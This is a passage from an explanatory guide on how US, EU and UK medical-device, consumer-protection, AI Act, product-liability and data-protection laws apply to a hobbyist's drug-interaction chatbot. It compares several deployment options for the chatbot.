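The case for light regulation is mostly about consequences. Premarket review is slow and expensive, and patients who can't use a chatbot will often use a search engine, which the FDA doesn't review. Strict rules could also drive away the developers most likely to follow them. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies stay with administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its demands because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig". There is also a free speech argument, since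 much of what a chatbot tells adults could lawfully appear in a book. The FDA says it supports wider access to decision support for patients.

The first argument is legally stronger, at least for an assistant with a medical headline. The second is a good reason for the FDA to leave low-risk tools alone, but it doesn't show that an untested drug assistant is low-risk. A publisher who wants light regulation should be willing to produce the evidence that would justify it.

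The current arrangement also favors publishers who make vague claims. The student makes a narrow, testable claim and therefore faces more legal risk than the maker of a general chatbot that gives the same answer about ibuprofen to far more people. A publisher could respond by deleting every mention of medicines from the page without changing the assistant, which would make the legal position less clear and give visitors less information about what the assistant can do.

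### Deceptive claims and health data

Other laws apply even if the assistant is not a medical device. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in or affecting commerce, and it covers individuals as well as companies, as the mole-checking and blood pressure app developers found. Anyone who makes a health claim needs to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for it beforehand. The student would struggle to defend "92% accurate" under that standard.

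A free demo with no income is an unlikely enforcement target, and the student could argue that it involves no commerce. A subscription, advertising or a link to a paid product would make that argument much weaker. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews and reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, so publishers shouldn't ask relatives to post five-star ratings.

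The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps that fall outside the medical privacy law for hospitals and insurers. It applies to personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw information from several sources and that the individual controls or that exist mainly for their use. The student's demo stores no text, so it almost certainly isn't one. It could become one if the student added accounts that saved each visitor's medicines and imported data from a pharmacy or fitness tracker.

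Sharing users' health data with an advertising company without their permission counts as a breach under this rule, just as a hack does. The publisher has to notify the affected people within 60 days and, if there are 500 or more, notify the FTC at the same time. Collecting less data is much less work than preparing for a breach, but then the student can't monitor real answers.

### State laws on AI and professional titles

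Some states have extended their licensing laws for health professionals to AI. California's AB 489 has applied since January 2026 to people who develop or deploy AI systems. It bans an AI system's advertising and functions from using terms that imply that a licensed human professional is giving the advice, and it extends existing limits on professional titles to AI developers. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards can enforce the law.

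A name like "AI Pharmacist" is debatable, because "AI" signals that no human is answering, but state law reserves the title "Pharmacist" for licence holders. An assistant that writes "as your pharmacist, I recommend" is a much clearer violation. The California law covers the assistant's functions as well as its advertising, so a student who keeps the title off the page should also check what the model calls itself.

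Other states have focused on mental health. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars people from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada prohibits AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. These laws would affect many of the GPTs that researchers found with "therapist" or "psychologist" in their names, but they barely affect a drug interaction assistant.

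The student doesn't know which states the demo's American visitors live in, so the simplest course is to follow the strictest of these laws for everyone. For this assistant, that mostly means choosing a plain name and testing that the model never claims to be a pharmacist.

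## Medical device, AI and liability law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Of the 1,000 questions the hypothetical demo receives each month, 300 come from the European Union and 100 from the United Kingdom. In the United States, the student might fit the exemption for software that advises professionals, or rely on the FDA's policy of not enforcing device rules on many interaction checkers for patients. EU law has neither, so the student's best argument there is that a hobby isn't a commercial activity.

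Devices offered online to people in the EU must comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, even if the publisher lives in the United States, as the student does. Authorities look for signs that a website's publisher is addressing Europeans, such as the language, currency or contact details, so a site doesn't fall under EU product rules merely because Europeans can open it. The student's page is in English and mentions Europe only in its emergency message, which gives the number 112. The student should keep the number, even though it is weak evidence of an EU audience.

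### What the maker intends

The regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease. The intended purpose is the use stated in the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. The main guide to applying this test is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The group is made up of member state representatives, and its guidance isn't legally binding. *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (Sobande, 2025) describes the June 2025 revision as useful clarifications with no substantive changes.

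The guidance has five decision steps, which work out as follows for the student:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data? The demo is, though a bare file of weights may not be.
2. Is it an accessory to another device, or does it control one? No.
3. Does it do more than store, transmit or simply search for information? Yes. Looking up records counts as simple search, but a search that uses language processing and contributes to a medical purpose doesn't, and the demo also writes an answer.
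4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Scientific literature and generic treatment pathways don't. A check of a visitor's own medicines does.
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own? With the headline "Check whether your medicines are safe to take together", almost certainly.

In 2017 the Court of Justice, which has the final word on EU law, decided a very similar question in *Snitem*. The case concerned Philips software that helped hospital doctors prescribe medicines. One function used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, and the court held that this function was a medical device even though the software never touched a patient's body. The case arose under an older directive, but the Coordination Group gives the matching example of software in a health record system that warns clinicians about possible drug interactions.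 Rebuilding the assistant for pharmacists, which might help in the United States, therefore wouldn't take it outside EU device law.

A general reference tool has a much better case for falling outside medical device law. Suppose the student renames the demo "Warfarin Interaction Search", removes the headline, and has the program show the relevant label text and abstracts for any product the visitor names. Every visitor who enters ibuprofen sees the same page, as in a library. If the assistant instead adjusts its answer to the age and kidney disease of a visitor's father, it is using patient data for a medical purpose. The student could avoid this by not accepting such details, but a 78-year-old with bad kidneys would then get a less useful answer.

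The Coordination Group also states that the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device. As in the United States, a publisher who makes vague claims can therefore face less legal risk than one who offers a narrow, carefully tested checker.

### Rule 11 and the risk classes

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The maker of ordinary class I software can declare compliance without outside review. Devices in class IIa or above need review by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices.

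Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software with a medical purpose that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body is in class I.

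Read literally, Rule 11 puts the student's demo in class III, alongside pacemakers, because bleeding on warfarin can kill. The Coordination Group reads it a little more leniently. It asks whether a wrong answer is reasonably likely to cause such harm, and its table, based on an international framework, also takes into account how much the software's output counts in the decision. For a critical condition, the table puts software that merely informs the decision in class IIa and software that drives it in class IIb. A visitor who has no pharmacist at hand and wants a yes or no is probably letting the assistant drive the decision, which would put the demo in class IIb.

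Medical software rarely falls into class I. The group regards providing information for diagnostic or treatment decisions as a general description of what medical software does, and its table has no class I entries. If the demo is a device at all, the student should expect class IIa or higher.

The student would then need a clinical evaluation, technical documentation, a quality system, a notified body's certificate and, as a manufacturer outside the EU, an authorised representative inside it. Since 28 May 2026 manufacturers have also had to register themselves and their devices in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, according to Jones Day's *Vital Signs* (2026). Established companies find these requirements difficult. Inspectors from 21 national authorities visited 30 device manufacturers between March 2024 and July 2025 and found at least one breach at every one, though none was critical.

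Enforcement against apps has been patchy. In 2024 a free blood pressure app with an estimated five million downloads included a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor", which suggested jet lag as the cause when a tester described chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight. The app had no device approval, yet it had ranked among the 50 most popular free health apps in Google's store in the five largest EU countries. EU guidance from June 2025 treats app platforms as businesses with their own duties under device law, as Mondaq's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* reports. It is less clear whether a site like Hugging Face, which hosts models and demos of every kind, counts as an app platform.

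### When giving software away is commercial

Most of the regulation's duties begin when a manufacturer makes a device available on the EU market. This means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Whether these duties apply to the student therefore depends on whether the student is acting commercially.

The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its general handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply qualifies depends on how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count as commercial activity.

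That helps the student, but a regulator might decide that the word "occasional" excludes a public demo. Uploading a model once is arguably an occasional supply, whereas a demo that answers 1,000 questions a month is a continuous service. The regulation also applies to devices that someone puts into service, and the definition of that term doesn't mention commercial activity. The student could reply that the definition refers to a device "made available", so the commercial test still applies. No court seems to have decided this for a free medical chatbot.

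The introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, gives the fullest official account of when hobby software becomes commercial. The Act doesn't apply to medical devices, so it serves only as an analogy, but it deals with most of the situations a publisher will meet.

- A donation button doesn't make a project commercial if the publisher isn't trying to make a profit. Donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the software can. If the student rents the $290-a-month processor mentioned earlier, $150 a month in donations is plainly cost recovery. With $600 a month, the student would have to show other costs.
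- Paying for hosting makes the student a customer, which isn't a commercial supply. Charging visitors for faster answers is.
- Advertising earns money from the traffic, so it almost certainly makes the supply commercial.
- Requiring visitors to hand over personal data can count as a kind of payment, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

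The publisher's other work can matter too. A pharmacist who puts a free interaction checker on their shop's website is promoting a business, even if the checker never earns anything.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose makers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and document accuracy. An AI product that falls under medical device law is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess it. Software in class IIa or above is therefore high-risk, and self-declared class I software normally isn't.

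These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products covered by sector laws. For the uses that the AI Act lists separately, they begin on 2 December 2027. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so anyone who publishes such a tool should plan for the earlier date.

A system already on the market before its deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the base model, which hobbyists often do, would probably be such a change. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers can skip some duplicate requirements.

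The duties for chatbots are much lighter and already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the provider of a system that talks to people has had to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. One line at the top of the student's page is enough. Providers must also mark generated text in a machine-readable way, as far as that is technically feasible at reasonable cost. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The student could add a tag to the page's code, but it disappears when a visitor copies the answer into a message.

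The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does little for a medical chatbot because it doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited ones, or systems subject to the chatbot and marking duties. It also doesn't cover components that their makers monetise, although the legislators noted that uploading a component to an open repository isn't monetisation in itself. If a base model's licence restricts what people may do with the model, as the terms of MedGemma and Llama do, an assistant built on it may not count as open source.

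The separate duties for makers of general-purpose models are unlikely to affect the student. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Where the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3 × 10²². Training the 3-billion-parameter model for three passes over 19,800 examples of 300 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is about a hundred thousand times below that threshold.

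### The proposed reform of device law

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices, drop the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and create a faster route for breakthrough products. For software, it would loosen Rule 11 so that more low-risk tools could stay in class I. It would also move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The July amendment moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

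The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on one text before the reform can become law. Parliament's health committee has backed the reform with some changes but kept most of the Commission's text (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December.

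TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing organisations, objects that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The association's members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome. The objection still has some merit for a drug interaction checker, because most hobbyists would have nobody else to catch their mistakes. The reform would also benefit such a checker less than a low-risk tool, because its errors can cause a fatal bleed. The current rules apply for now.

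### Product liability after 9 December 2026

Device law determines whether the student may publish the assistant, but the student may also have to compensate people it injures under liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody proves carelessness. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and manufacturers can't exclude liability with a disclaimer.

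Older software stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification can make it a new product. If the student puts a heavily retrained version 1.1 online after its test on 12 December 2026, the new rules could apply to it.

Claimants usually struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complicated product, and the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

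If the demo were a commercial product and a visitor bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin on the demo's advice, the visitor would still have to show what the demo had answered, and the student keeps no text. But the court may presume that the demo was defective if it is an uncertified class IIb device. A model card that reports 24 missed dangers out of 300 would also help the claimant. Not testing would still be a mistake, because a maker without test results has very little evidence to rebut a presumption.

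The student could also argue that a wrong answer is only information, not a product defect. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic skin reaction and sued. The Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes pure information, such as the content of e-books. The comparison with a newspaper is probably weak, because an assistant is software that produces a new answer for each visitor. The comparison is stronger if the program only displays text that a pharmacist has approved.

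The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which is its most important limit for an individual. Uploading such software to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. If a company builds the student's free weights into a paid app, an injured user can sue the company under the directive, but not the student. The student loses this protection by charging for the software, or by supplying it in exchange for personal data used for anything other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

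The free demo is also protected because the directive applies only to products supplied commercially, whatever their licence. Despite both protections, a claimant could still sue for negligence under national law, but would have to prove that the student was careless.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. An injured person relies on that national law, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties for private individuals. If a state is late, its older product liability law still applies, and judges must interpret it as far as possible in line with the directive. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, lists the measures each state has reported.

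### The United Kingdom

Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation. Great Britain has its own Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the 2002 Regulations. As in the EU, the basic test is the manufacturer's intended purpose.

The MHRA said in March 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. It said a model probably is a device if someone has developed, adapted or directed it towards a medical purpose, or if its developer claims it can be used medically. The student's demo meets both conditions, because the student fine-tuned the model on drug interactions and advertises it for checking medicines. The agency also doesn't accept a general disclaimer, such as "this is not a medical device", when the developer makes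 or implies medical claims elsewhere.

The MHRA treats software for professionals somewhat more leniently than the EU does. Decision support may fall outside the rules if it only gives health professionals information and they rely on their own knowledge to decide. If it calculates or interprets data that the professional doesn't review, it may be a medical device. A search tool that shows pharmacists the abstracts would probably fall outside the rules, while a chatbot that summarises them would be less likely to.

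The student's hobby argument is weaker in Great Britain, where the definition of placing a device on the market, inherited from the old directives, includes devices supplied free of charge and doesn't mention commercial activity. But these older rules put much stand-alone software in class I, where the maker declares compliance, registers with the MHRA and, if based abroad, appoints a UK representative. The MHRA has been rewriting the rules and intends to move more software into higher classes, so makers should check the current rules before relying on class I.

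The EU's new liability directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective goods, but it is doubtful whether downloaded software counts as goods. The Act gives a defence to anyone who supplied the product outside any business and without seeking a profit. As in the EU, a claim for negligence is still possible.

### Logging health questions

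Recording visitors' questions would help the student find mistakes, but it would be subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its near-identical UK version. The exemption for personal and household activities doesn't cover a service open to the public. The law also covers publishers outside Europe who offer the service to people there, so the same signs of an intended audience matter here.

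A list of a person's medicines counts as sensitive data. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that what customers enter when ordering pharmacy medicines online is health data, even if no prescription is needed. A publisher who records users' questions about their medicines with identifying details, such as a name or an internet address, will normally need explicit consent. The publisher must also explain the purpose, keep the data secure, delete it when it is no longer needed, and report serious breaches to a regulator within 72 hours.

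Storing nothing reduces these duties but does not remove them, because the program still processes each question and the hosting company may keep its own records. The Dutch data protection authority updated its guide to health data in the cloud in March 2026, and Jones Day reports that it now covers data from digital health apps and the roles of everyone involved, including IT suppliers. The student should at least find out what the host logs and state this on the page.

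If the student wants to record questions, the safest design is an unticked box reading "Save this question so that I can check the answer", with names removed automatically and questions deleted after 30 days. The demo must work just as well if the visitor leaves the box empty, because making consent a condition of use would undermine it. That condition could also make the supply commercial under the liability directive, since improving medical accuracy isn't among the permitted purposes.

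### Four versions of the assistant

The table applies if the publisher addresses people in the EU and the UK, and if the paid app, the demo and the clinic's tool all check an individual's medicines.

| Rules | Weights only, free | Free public demo | Paid app | Tool for one clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Probably not, if it is a hobby release without medical claims | Disputed: it meets the definition of a device, but the supply may not be commercial | Yes, class IIa or higher | Yes, with a partial exemption if the clinic makes the tool itself |
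| AI Act, high-risk duties from August 2028 | No, unless device law applies | Only if device law applies | Yes | Yes if bought in, probably not if made in-house |
| AI Act, chatbot notice and text marking | Falls on whoever builds a chatbot from the weights | Probably yes | Yes | Yes, though staff may already know it is an AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, if open source and non-commercial | Probably not, while it stays non-commercial | Yes | Yes for a seller, probably not for a clinic's own tool |
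| Data protection | Falls on whoever runs a copy | Yes, even without logs | Yes | Yes, mainly for the clinic |
| Device law in Great Britain | Doubtful, depends on the claims | Probably yes | Yes | Yes if bought in, mostly not if made in-house |

The first two columns can change quickly, for example if the model card links to the demo or the demo page carries an advertisement.

Under the regulation's exemption, a health institution in the EU can make and use its own devices without a notified body, but the devices must still meet the general safety requirements. The institution must also have a suitable quality system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use. It can't pass the device to another organisation, so a doctor who emails the tool to a friend at another hospital is outside the exemption.

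The institution must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. That would be hard for a drug interaction checker, because hospitals can already buy one. The exemption applies only to the institution, so if the student builds the tool at home and sells it to the clinic, the student is an ordinary manufacturer, even if the clinic is the only customer.
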